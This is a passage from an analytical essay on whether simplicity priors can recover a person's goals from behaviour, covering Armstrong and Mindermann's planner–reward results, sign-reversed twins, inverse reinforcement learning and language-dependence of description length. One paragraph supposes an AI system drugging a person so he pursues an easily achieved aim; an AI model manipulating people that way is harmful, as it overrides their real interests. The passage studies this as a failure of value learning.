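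A language is *c*-reasonable if applying any of these three sequences, or the sign reversal alone, adds at most *c* bits to the Kolmogorov complexity of any pair. In symbols, *K*(*F*(*p*, *R*)) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* for each such transformation *F* and every pair (*p*, *R*). Ordinary programming languages express all six operations briefly, though someone could design a language in which a minus sign takes a million bits, and the choice of language raises problems of its own.

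Transforming the shortest pair that produces π into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most *c* bits, so all three are within *c* bits of the minimum length.

### The maze again

This seems to conflict with the maze of 100 cells, where the single-goal account took 56.6 bits and the table of moves took 200. But that table listed every move separately, and Kolmogorov complexity also allows a program that computes the table from the goal. The reward function can be "1 for whatever move the shortest-route planner would make toward this cell, 0 for any other". If that instruction and the greedy planner together add 20 bits, the lengths are as follows.

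| Cells in the maze | Goal and planner (bits) | Greedy pair, computed from the goal (bits) | Table written out (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.6 | 76.6 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 20,000 |

The advantage over the written table grows with the size of the maze, while the advantage over the computed table stays at 20 bits. A code that makes the observer state each move separately therefore tests whether the moves have something in common. Kolmogorov complexity also detects this, since the shortest description of the policy is far shorter than 200 bits, but it is much less useful for deciding where the goal belongs. The computed greedy pair also contains the goal cell and the search for a route to it, but as part of the rule for deciding which moves to reward.

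Under a simplicity prior, a gap of 20 bits still favours the goal by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat *c* as the smallest difference in length that the observer considers significant, and count anything below it as a tie. An observer who takes the prior literally has no reason to ignore smaller differences. In the maze, with these assumed lengths, simplicity picks out the right pair.

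The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair, but it does not establish the length of the right pair. If the right pair is the shortest, a literal simplicity prior gives it more weight than any single degenerate pair. If it is 20 bits longer than a degenerate pair, the same prior makes it about a million times less likely than that pair. Whether simplicity can identify a person's goals therefore depends mainly on the length of the right pair.

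### Counting computation time

A greedy planner has to check the reward of every available action, and each check of *R*_π runs the whole policy again. With four moves, it does the same work four times. A speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones, might therefore seem to rule out the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways of counting time:

*Kt*(*p*, *R*) = min [ *l*(α_p) + *l*(α_R) + log *t* ],

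*KT*(*p*, *R*) = min [ *l*(α_p) + *l*(α_R) + *t* ],

where α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward function, *l* is a program's length, and *t* is the time the two programs take to run together.

Neither version affects the indifferent pair, which doesn't use its reward function and so takes about as long to run as the policy. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's source code. If the code has the form "reward whatever π does", the planner runs π once and returns its action. For any other reward function, it checks the actions as before. The modified planner always chooses the same action as the original greedy planner, and the change adds only a little length and time. This part of the result depends on the extra assumption that planners can read code.

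Counting time can still change how the goal compares with a table written out in full. Suppose printing the 100 moves takes 100 steps, and working them out from the goal takes 400.

| What counts | Goal and planner | Table written out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.6 | 200 |
| Length plus log₂ of time | 65.3 | 206.6 |
| Length plus time | 456.6 | 300 |

A speed prior favours the table if each step adds a full bit to the penalty, because looking up a move takes fewer steps than finding a route. Such a prior can therefore favour separate preferences over a goal, though it does little to distinguish the goal from a greedy pair computed from it.

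Armstrong and Mindermann also reject limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. The greedy pair would pass the first limit because its planner is very short, and the indifferent pair would pass the second because its reward function is the shortest possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could still divide situations into two groups by a simple rule and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. The combined pair spreads the complexity over both halves and is no more believable.

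### Reversing the signs

For any planner *p*, the planner −*p* produces from a reward function *R* the behaviour that *p* would produce from −*R*. Hence (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour π, their negatives fit it equally well. For example, if a woman takes the best route to the 7.52 every morning, she could want to catch it and know the area, or she could dread it and be very bad at avoiding it.

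In a *c*-reasonable language, the twins differ by at most *c* bits. Which twin has the few extra minus signs depends on a convention, and this weakens the reply, also available for the greedy pair, that the extra signs count against the reversed account. Engineers often write a control problem as a cost to minimise, and a program that minimises costs is as short as one that maximises rewards. The same program and numbers describe a competent system if the numbers are costs and a perversely incompetent one if they are rewards, so the observer has to specify whether high numbers mean "wanted".

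The reversed twin is also the worst one to act on by mistake. It is central to the proof that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner risks at least half of the maximum regret. Suppose the best policy scores 10 under *R* and the worst scores −6. Under −*R*, the best score is 6. If an assistant's policy scores *v* under *R*, its regret is 10 − *v* if the person wants *R*, and 6 + *v* if she wants −*R*. These add up to 16 for every *v*, so at least one of them is 8 or more. The assistant can limit its worst regret to 8 by choosing a policy that scores 2 under *R*, but that policy doesn't help her much under either goal.

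### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the planner–reward pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones. Conjecture 9 in the published version is roughly that, for human policies, a reasonable pair is not close to the shortest that fits. They support it with informal arguments. A reasonable pair has to include people's biases and the limits of their planning. It must also contain information that the policy lacks, such as which habits are mistakes. Philosophers and economists have long tried to write down such an account without success.

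An earlier version had a theorem in place of the conjecture. It measured how far a person's action falls short of the highest immediate reward in each situation *s*:

*B*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) − max over *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*).

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, *B* is 0 everywhere, and for the double negative it is −1 everywhere. For a person with ordinary biases and long-term plans, it should vary between situations in a complicated way. The theorem assumes that describing the policy and *B* together requires more than 5*C* bits beyond what the policy alone requires, where *C* bounds the length of several basic pieces of code. Under this assumption, the reasonable pair is longer than all three degenerate pairs.

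In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called that assumption strong and unjustified, and pointed out that *C* might be large, which would make it even stronger. The reviewer thought the central claim was probably true but needed more rigorous support. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

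The assumption fails for the creature in the maze. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal cell and 0 for every other move. If it always takes the shortest route, it never gives up an immediate reward, so *B* is 0 everywhere and adds no information. This doesn't count against Conjecture 9, since the creature isn't human, but it means the conjecture gives no reason to expect simplicity to fail on simple systems.

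### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of events *E* by initial conditions *C* and laws *L*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. This has the same form as *p*(*R*) = π and also allows degenerate pairs. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that *E* happens, or they could be all of *E*, with laws that do nothing. Another participant objected that the true laws must be far shorter than a bare list of events. Kokotajlo answered that the degenerate law can instead contain the shortest program for generating *E*, just as the greedy pair in the maze can contain the goal.

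The informal arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to the laws of physics. These laws are complicated, they contain information that the history of events lacks, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity can't help to find them.

Kokotajlo also stated the possibility that Conjecture 9 would rule out, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the intended pair, the one people would endorse, is the shortest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, so a search starting with the shortest pairs would find the intended one first. In the maze, with the lengths assumed above, such a search finds the goal at 56.6 bits and the greedy pair at 76.6.

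Kokotajlo's everyday example is a person who talks a great deal about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and to ineffective causes. Two explanations fit everything she does. One is that she wants the poor to be better off, and a series of special circumstances explains why she gives as she does. The other, which is much shorter, is that she wants her friends and herself to believe that she cares about the poor. He suggests that anyone who concludes from her behavior that she doesn't really care is using something like Occam's razor to infer her preferences.

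In the example, we can use simplicity to choose between the two accounts only after we have chosen a planner. Both accounts assume that the person acts fairly sensibly to get what she wants. If any planner were allowed, "she wants to give exactly what she gave, on exactly those occasions" would also fit, and so would the reversed version of either account.

Armstrong answered that physicists have a different task. They want to predict what happens, in the actual world and in imagined ones, which corresponds to learning the policy. Dividing the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. He argued that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, while someone who wanted to serve a person's preferences would still have to choose between planner-reward pairs.

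Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that even someone who knew every event in history would want to know what would have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the Internet. An observer whose theory consisted of empty initial conditions and the law "*E* happens" would have to answer that nothing would have changed.

Kokotajlo is right that explanation in physics needs more than a list of events, but physicists have evidence that we lack for planners. As another participant noted, the laws of physics repeatedly turn one state of the world into the next, so we can observe many examples of their inputs and outputs. A person's policy is a single output of her planner, and we never observe the input, her reward function.

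If the woman walks to the market on Saturdays by equally sensible routes, a good guess is that her goal has changed and her planner has not. But making that guess already requires assuming something about both.

### Bias and the zipped files

Armstrong defends the conjecture mainly by appealing to facts about bias. The intended pair implies, for instance, that anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not. The degenerate pairs contain no such distinctions, since nothing is a mistake under the greedy pair and everything is under the double negative.

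He compares the pairs to zipped files compressed as far as possible. One file unpacks into a picture, which stands for the policy, and perhaps a small blank one. The other unpacks into the same picture and a detailed one, which stands for the facts about bias. If the detailed picture contains anything that one can't work out from the first, the second file has to be larger.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function, then the second picture comes almost free. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the disagreement is about the last term in

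*K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) + *K*(*B* | π*) − constant,

where *B* now stands for all the facts about bias and π* is the shortest program for the policy. The term *K*(*B* | π*) is the number of further bits needed to get the facts about bias from that program. If there were a hundred independent facts worth one bit each, and the program settled none of them, a simplicity prior would penalise the intended pair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If the program contained the intended pair, the penalty would be a few bits.

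Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to derive the facts about bias from the policy, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it. That evidence seems weak, because nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either, and no general method exists for finding such programs. People could therefore easily have missed a simple way to get from the policy to the facts about bias.

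One of Rohin Shah's two further objections concerned what produces behaviour. An account of physics can answer questions about imagined situations because the same simple laws apply whatever the starting point. But Shah would be astonished if human behaviour were driven by people trying to maximise a reward function in their heads. If he is right, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for a human policy to be divided into a planner and a reward function.

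His other objection was that there must be many pairs about as long as the intended one. If there are *N* of them, the chance that the intended pair is the shortest is about 1/*N*.

Kokotajlo replied that "about as long" is different from "as long". Anyone can add a pointless twist to a good theory, but the twist makes the theory longer, so a search for the shortest one never chooses it. This reply covers rivals that contain the intended pair, but not pairs that divide the policy differently. For example, someone who buys expensive chocolate may like the taste or may be overimpressed by high prices, and neither explanation is the other with something added. The number of rivals also matters if an observer weighs all the pairs instead of choosing the shortest. A thousand rivals, each 10 bits longer than the intended pair, together weigh about as much as it does.

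This exchange doesn't undermine the proved results. Any reward function can fit the behaviour, the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and if a pair is close to the shortest, so is its reversed version. Conjecture 9 remains unproved, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis shows that the formal results don't imply it. Shah's point about what drives behaviour is still a good reason to think the conjecture is true of people, but it gives little reason to think so of a chess program, which its makers built around a goal and a search.

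Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, for somewhat different reasons. He expects the best theory of a human mind to have many components. People would then have to debate which of them an AI system should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and counting bits wouldn't settle that. He also worries about very short programs that produce a policy in a bizarre way. A simple universe might evolve beings who simulate ours and write Kokotajlo's policy in flaming letters, in which case "run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" could be a short program for everything he does. A speed prior would heavily penalize that program, so he thinks some such prior might work better, though he isn't sure.

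### Assumptions about rationality

People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they haven't learned from behaviour alone, called normative assumptions. Such an assumption lets an observer prefer one pair of planner and reward function to another even though both produce the same policy, so no observation of the policy could support the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

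Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching television" seems to report both a goal and a failing. In reply to a suggestion that an observer could learn people's goals from statements like this, Armstrong said that speaking is also behaviour, so the observer still has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. Assuming that people are mostly truthful when they discuss morality would make a great deal of evidence available, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite this as an example of a useful normative assumption.

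Simplicity becomes useful again once an observer makes assumptions like this. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it is simpler to suppose that all or most incidents of shame or rage mean similar things than to interpret each one independently. An observer who has decided that shame usually marks a mistake can then state this rule once and apply it to thousands of incidents.

The choice of assumption has practical consequences, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a case of manipulation. Suppose an AI system could inject someone with a drug that makes him pursue a new aim with perfect efficiency. One account is that he is always rational and his reward function includes the new aim whenever he is drugged. Another is that his reward function never changes and the drug overrides his planner. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, with and without the drug. Each needs a clause about the drug,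 which should take a similar number of bits whether it is in the reward function or the planner. Yet on the first account, a system designed to satisfy him might do well to inject him and give him an aim that is very easy to achieve. Even if the system assigned this account a low probability, the possible gain could be large enough that it would still inject him.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

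Later work has mostly assumed a planner and asked what the observer can then learn. The field that infers reward functions from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, has an ambiguity of its own even when the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the family of reward functions that an observer can't tell apart:

*r*_h(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β Σ *h*(*s*′) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*).

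Here β is the discount applied to the next step, *p* gives the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, and *h* can assign any number to each situation. In the maze, let *h* be 5 for one cell and 0 elsewhere, with β = 0.9. Entering that cell adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two changes cancel, so the creature behaves as before.

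If a creature chooses among four moves in each of 100 cells with some randomness, an observer has to infer 400 unknown rewards from only 300 independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each cell add up to 1. The observer needs 100 further restrictions, such as knowing the reward for one move in every cell. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are.

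Observing the system in a second environment can help, however. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that two environments with sufficiently different rules of movement are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. But adding more environments never removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a planner that ignores its reward function can ignore it in all of them.

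*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens if the observer assumes the wrong planner. Let *f* be the assumed planner and *g* the real one. The observer sees the behaviour *g*(*R*₂) and infers some *R*₁ with *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). The assumption is robust to this error if *R*₁ and *R*₂ are always equivalent for the observer's purpose, for example if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if *f* passes this test when it is also the real planner, it is robust to exactly those planners that are equivalent to applying *f* to a harmlessly altered reward function. If the purpose is to rank policies, the harmless alterations are multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding terms that cancel like the bonus above, and shifting reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average.

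This result separates mild errors from serious ones. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the long-run value of the action and β now measures how reliably the system picks good actions. If the observer assumes β = 1 and the real value is 2, the inferred rewards are twice the true ones, but the ranking of policies is still correct. If the system works against its own reward function, the observer infers −*R* and gets the ranking backwards. A Boltzmann-rational system with the opposite goal would behave in exactly the same way, so the data would not reveal the error.

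Even if the assumption of perfect optimality is true, an observer who sees only the best policy generally can't recover the ranking of the other policies, because two reward functions can have the same best policy and rank all the others differently.

Beliefs add a further unknown. If the woman walks to a closed station, she may want something other than a train or may not know about the closure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore extends the analysis from reward functions to world models, which also include a system's beliefs about how other things in its environment are related. It examines which actions a system might take in new conditions, given everything its past behaviour leaves open.

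A cautious observer can also act without settling on one reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect all the reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. Their algorithm applies this to comparing two policies. The method is useful only with some prior limit on the planner. If both *R* and −*R* fit, and one policy beats the other by 3 points under *R*, it loses by 3 points under −*R*, so the worst case is a 3-point loss whichever policy the observer chooses.

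## Whether a short description depends on the observer's concepts

In the maze, the creature's goal was 20 bits shorter than the greedy pair computed from it. That difference depends on the description language as well as on the creature. In a language with a one-word command for "reward whatever this policy does" and no command for "find the shortest route", the difference could shrink or reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their proof to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Hutter (2011), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, calling Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity". A theorem from the 1960s partly supports this claim.

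### The invariance theorem

A programming language is universal if it can express every computation that any other language can. For any two universal languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every object *x*.

The proof puts an interpreter for *V*, written in *U*, in front of the shortest program for *x* in *V*. The result is a program for *x* in *U*, so *K*_U(*x*) is at most *K*_V(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping *U* and *V* gives the bound in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on *x*, so *c* is the same for a ten-bit string and for the record of a whole lifetime.

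The theorem puts no limit on the size of *c*. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, considers a string *s* of a million coin tosses. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for *s* almost certainly takes about a million bits. Müller then defines a second language in which the one-bit program 0 prints *s*, and any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of itself in the ordinary language. The second language is also universal, and every object takes at most one bit more in it than in the ordinary language. But the complexity of *s* drops from about a million bits to one. Starting with a longer *s* can make *c* arbitrarily large.

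Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the difference between a sequence's complexities per symbol in those languages shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first, we can still find two languages in which its complexities differ by any amount.

A language could likewise have a one-bit name for the creature's whole table of moves, making the table shorter to describe than the goal with its planner, which would take 57.6 bits. But designing such a language requires already knowing the table or guessing it from 2²⁰⁰ possibilities, so an observer can avoid this problem by choosing a language before watching the creature. Choosing early doesn't help against the greedy pair, because the instruction to reward whatever a policy does mentions no particular creature, and a language can include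 it before any creature has moved.

If one account is shorter than another in one language, it is certain to be shorter in a second language only if the difference in length exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters. A difference of 20 bits is probably too small, since an interpreter for a whole programming language is usually far longer than that.

### A planner that takes 150 bits

The 50 bits assumed for the creature's planner also depend on the language. They may be too many if the language has a built-in command for shortest routes, and too few if the observer has to write out the search step by step. If the planner takes 150 bits, the single-goal account takes 156.6 bits without exceptions, 197.8 with five and 206.0 with six. It is then shorter than the 200-bit table only with up to five exceptions, compared with 17 when the planner takes 50 bits. If a creature strays in ten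 cells, an observer with the 50-bit planner will say that it has a goal, while an observer with the 150-bit planner will say that it has a list of habits, although both recorded the same moves.

In larger mazes, the extra 100 bits matter much less.

| Cells in the maze | Table of moves (bits) | Exceptions allowed with a 50-bit planner | Exceptions allowed with a 150-bit planner |
|---|---|---|---|
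| 100 | 200 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 167 | 159 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,340 | 1,333 |

The two observers disagree about a creature that strays in a tenth of the cells of the smallest maze, but would agree about one that did so in either of the larger mazes. Larger mazes don't make the comparison between the goal and the computed greedy pair any less dependent on the observer's language, because the pair's description was 20 bits longer than the goal's in mazes of every size. A language that shortens the pair's description by 40 bits relative to the goal's therefore makes it the shorter of the two in all of them.

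### What more data can correct

For prediction, a poor choice of language does limited damage. Take two accounts *A* and *B* with lengths *L*(*A*) and *L*(*B*), and let *D* be the data. Under a simplicity prior, the odds after seeing the data are

*P*(*A* | *D*) / *P*(*B* | *D*) = 2^(*L*(*B*) − *L*(*A*)) × *P*(*D* | *A*) / *P*(*D* | *B*).

Suppose account *A* correctly predicts every move with certainty, account *B* gives each actual move a probability of one quarter, and a badly chosen language makes *A* 100 bits longer than *B*. At first the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against *A*. Each move multiplies the odds in favour of *A* by 4, so the odds are even after 50 moves and about a million to one in favour of *A* after 60.

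Sterkenburg gives a general bound of this kind. If a predictor averages the forecasts of many others, giving the *i*-th a starting weight *w*(*i*), its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the *i*-th by at most −log *w*(*i*). If that weight is 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length in bits of the *i*-th predictor's description, the excess is at most *L* bits, however long the sequence.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses a related result about Solomonoff priors, which are simplicity priors over all the programs in a universal language. As data accumulate, the predictions of two Solomonoff priors based on different languages almost surely converge, meaning that any exceptions lie in a set of sequences to which the priors give zero probability.

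Neth's dilemma is that no one can compute a Solomonoff prior, and the computable approximations to it need not converge. Every computable prior gives zero probability to some sequence that a program could generate. One such sequence is built by always choosing the next bit that the prior makes less likely. A second prior may give that sequence a positive probability, and two observers who use these priors may then disagree forever. So even for prediction, eventual agreement is guaranteed only for priors that no one can compute.

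For goals, the convergence guarantee would not be enough even if people could use the method, because it covers only what observers expect to see. Let *A* be the account in which the woman wants the 7.52, and *B* its reversed twin, in which she dreads it. Both give the same probability to everything she might do, so the last factor in the formula is always 1, and the odds between them depend only on the observer's language. If *A* is 20 bits shorter than *B* in one observer's language and 20 bits longer in another's, the first observer will put the odds at about a million to one for *A* and the second at about a million to one against it, even after both learn her whole policy.

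### Goals that change on a set date

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in 1955 to make a point about evidence. In Neth's wording, a thing is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Which word seems simpler depends on the words a speaker starts with. To someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions observation. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to define green as grue if observed and bleen if not. Neth makes the same point about programs. In Python, printing zeros forever takes less code than printing ten zeros followed by ones, but in a "gruesome" universal language it takes more.

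Goals can have this form too. Suppose a maze has cells of four colours, and call a cell grue if it is green before 1 June or blue from then on, and bleen if it is blue before 1 June or green from then on. Specifying one of four colours takes 2 bits, and specifying a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits.

| What the creature seeks | With words for green and blue | With words for grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
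| Green cells all year | 2 bits | 12.5 bits |
| Green cells until 1 June, then blue | 12.5 bits | 2 bits |

The second creature has two goals when described in one vocabulary and a single lasting goal when described in the other. In May, when both creatures behave alike, the two observers give odds of about 1,450 to 1 in opposite directions. Orseau and colleagues' penalty for switching goals would not show which observer is right, because their experimenters chose the list of goals by hand, and anyone could add "the grue balloon" to it.

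Behaviour in June will settle this disagreement, though the same disagreement could then arise about July. No behaviour could settle the next example. Suppose someone claims that on 1 June the woman will stop wanting the 7.52 and start dreading it, and that her skill at getting what she wants will become an equal skill at getting what she dreads. She will still walk to the station, just as the ordinary account predicts. In English, this account needs extra bits to specify the date and the two reversals. But a language could have single words for "wants until 1 June, then dreads" and "skilled until 1 June, then perversely unskilled", and in that language the ordinary account would need to specify the date.

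### A traveller who pays to go in a circle

The observer's vocabulary also determines what counts as an outcome. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, and the traveller could have stayed put, this looks irrational, because the traveller ends up back at the start with $150 less. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories that include a round trip. An observer who can only list cities would attribute three preferences that no fixed ranking can satisfy, but one who has the concept of a round trip can attribute a single short goal.

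Coherence arguments do not determine which kind of outcome an observer should use. Limiting outcomes to momentary states would exclude some ordinary human goals. Ngo's example is wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to show whether the author succeeded. Another example, which he credits to Rohin Shah, is wanting to play a great song all the way through, rather than just playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

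Even with momentary states, an observer can always avoid calling the traveller incoherent. The traveller comes back a little older and with new memories, so San Francisco at the end of the trip is not quite the same outcome as San Francisco at the start. People ignore such differences because they seldom care about them, but no coherence theorem requires a system to ignore them. Ngo concluded that it was better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later wrote that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence but still stood by the broad argument.

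### Observers who already have a theory of mind

People may rarely notice these choices partly because they share a way of making them. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that people use evolved machinery for empathy to divide each other's behaviour into preferences and failures of rationality. Because human goals and human ways of predicting others evolved together, the same machinery helps people infer goals and predict behaviour. A good guess about what someone wants then usually improves predictions of what they will do, and the division feels like a plain fact about the person.

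For an observer without this machinery, the description is much longer. Armstrong compares it to explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry. That is a short explanation for people, who know what anger is, but an observer who had to start from nothing would find electromagnetism far shorter. In symbols, let *h* be the human machinery for understanding minds. Then

*K*(*p*, *R*) ≤ *K*(*h*) + *K*(*p*, *R* | *h*) + constant,

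where the second term on the right is the number of bits needed to specify the planner and reward function for someone who already has *h*. That term can be small even if *K*(*p*, *R*) is very large. Armstrong thinks that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it would not be wrong.

The commenter Veedrac objected that people really do like some things more than others. A temperature scale can use higher numbers for colder things, but that doesn't make heat a matter of opinion. Veedrac also asked whether an observer who fully understood experience would still be unable to say what people prefer. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would attribute any particular set of preferences to people, and said that preferences in a subjective sense were enough for his purposes.

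Someone with an unlabelled thermometer can find out which end means hot by putting it in ice and then in boiling water, but behaviour alone offers no such test to tell "wanted" from "dreaded". If Veedrac is right that the difference lies in a person's emotional state, an observer might find it by examining the person's mind or brain. Armstrong's argument about behaviour would not rule that out.

### Looking for a neutral vocabulary

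David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proposed that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of who describes them. Many perverse combinations of beliefs and desires fit a person's behaviour, because a strange desire can compensate for a strange belief, so Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute desires for natural things where possible. For example, a person may want a long life but is unlikely to have a basic desire for a long life with a special exception for people born on a Monday.

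One way to compare how natural two properties are is to define both in terms of the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and see which definition is shorter. This measures description length in a privileged language. A definition of "train" in that language would be enormous, but a definition of "train until 1 June and tram afterwards" would be longer still, so the method excludes grue-like goals. It doesn't exclude the reversed twin, because wanting the 7.52 and dreading it involve the same train. To exclude the twin, Lewis needs his further principle that an interpreter should make people come out reasonable, and that principle assumes something about the planner.

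Müller tried to find a neutral language without relying on philosophical judgement. He reasoned that contrived computers should be hard to emulate. The machine with the one-bit program for *s* starts behaving like an ordinary machine as soon as it reads a 1, while an ordinary machine would have to read about a million particular bits to start behaving like the contrived one. He therefore considered a random walk in which a computer reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it emulate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer could serve as that computer's probability. Averaging over all computers would then give a complexity that did not depend on any one of them.

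Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all universal computers. There is an endless series of computers, each of which very probably turns into a slightly modified copy of itself, and a walk that enters the series follows it forever with probability at least 0.2887. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stable distribution, such as a set in which a certain string of bits resets every computer to the same universal machine. But for each set that works, relabeling all the outputs by a computable rule can produce another that works equally well, so none is uniquely natural.

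He interprets relabelling as giving new names to the objects that the strings describe. Swapping the string for "green" with the string for "grue" is one such relabelling. He argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet the same difficulty. This claim goes beyond his theorems, but it fits the case of goals well.

The AI researcher John Wentworth looks for common concepts in the physical world instead. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts from the observation that most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away. The motion of each molecule in a gas soon becomes irrelevant to anything at a distance, but the temperature and pressure of the gas still matter. Wentworth suggests that the information that matters at a distance can usually be summarized briefly, that these summaries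 correspond to the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at them.

If he is right, observers would tend to agree on "station" and "train" without first agreeing on a programming language. A concept like grue would be a poor summary, since nothing about the light from a green cell changes on 1 June. The hypothesis is empirical and could hold for trains but not for more abstract things. To help with the reversed twin, it would also have to cover the concept of wanting, because an observer could learn every useful summary of the woman's surroundings without learning whether she wants the train or dreads it.

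### Using the system's own concepts

An observer could also measure the length of a goal's description in the system's own concepts. If the creature's internal map marks grue cells, then "go to grue cells" is a short description of its goal, whatever the observer's vocabulary. The observer would need to know what those concepts are, and a record of behaviour is not enough to establish that.

The concepts may also change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents that replace the ontology their goals refer to. One agent learns classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its old goal no longer gives a definite value to the states it now believes in. An agent could avoid this by having goals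 only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same, but de Blanc rejects that solution because agents' builders usually care about the world outside.

He instead tries to translate the goal. Let *T*₀ describe how the old model predicts the effect of an action, and *T*₁ how the new one does. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. De Blanc looks for maps that make

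φ⁻¹ *T*₀ φ ≈ *T*₁

for every action, and the same with the models exchanged. In other words, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, predict there, translate back, and get nearly the right answer. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

In his test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants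 to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The same map is less successful with other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, the translation would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The goal would now refer to two cells instead of one, and an observer who measured its length after the change would find it more complicated. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones.

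A person can face the same problem. If the railway replaces the 7.52 with trains at 7.44 and 8.03, the woman's goal has to be restated to fit the new timetable. She may have wanted the train before eight, the train nearest to 7.52, or any train that got her to work by nine, and she may never have distinguished these goals.

### Justifying the preference for simplicity

Choosing a language would matter less if there were a general reason to trust short descriptions. Solomonoff's theory of prediction seems to provide one, since its simplicity prior eventually learns any pattern that a program can generate. Sterkenburg argues that simplicity is not what makes it succeed. A weighted average of predictors does well because it includes a good predictor with some positive weight. The proof of his bound uses only the inequality

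ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*) μ_i(*x*),

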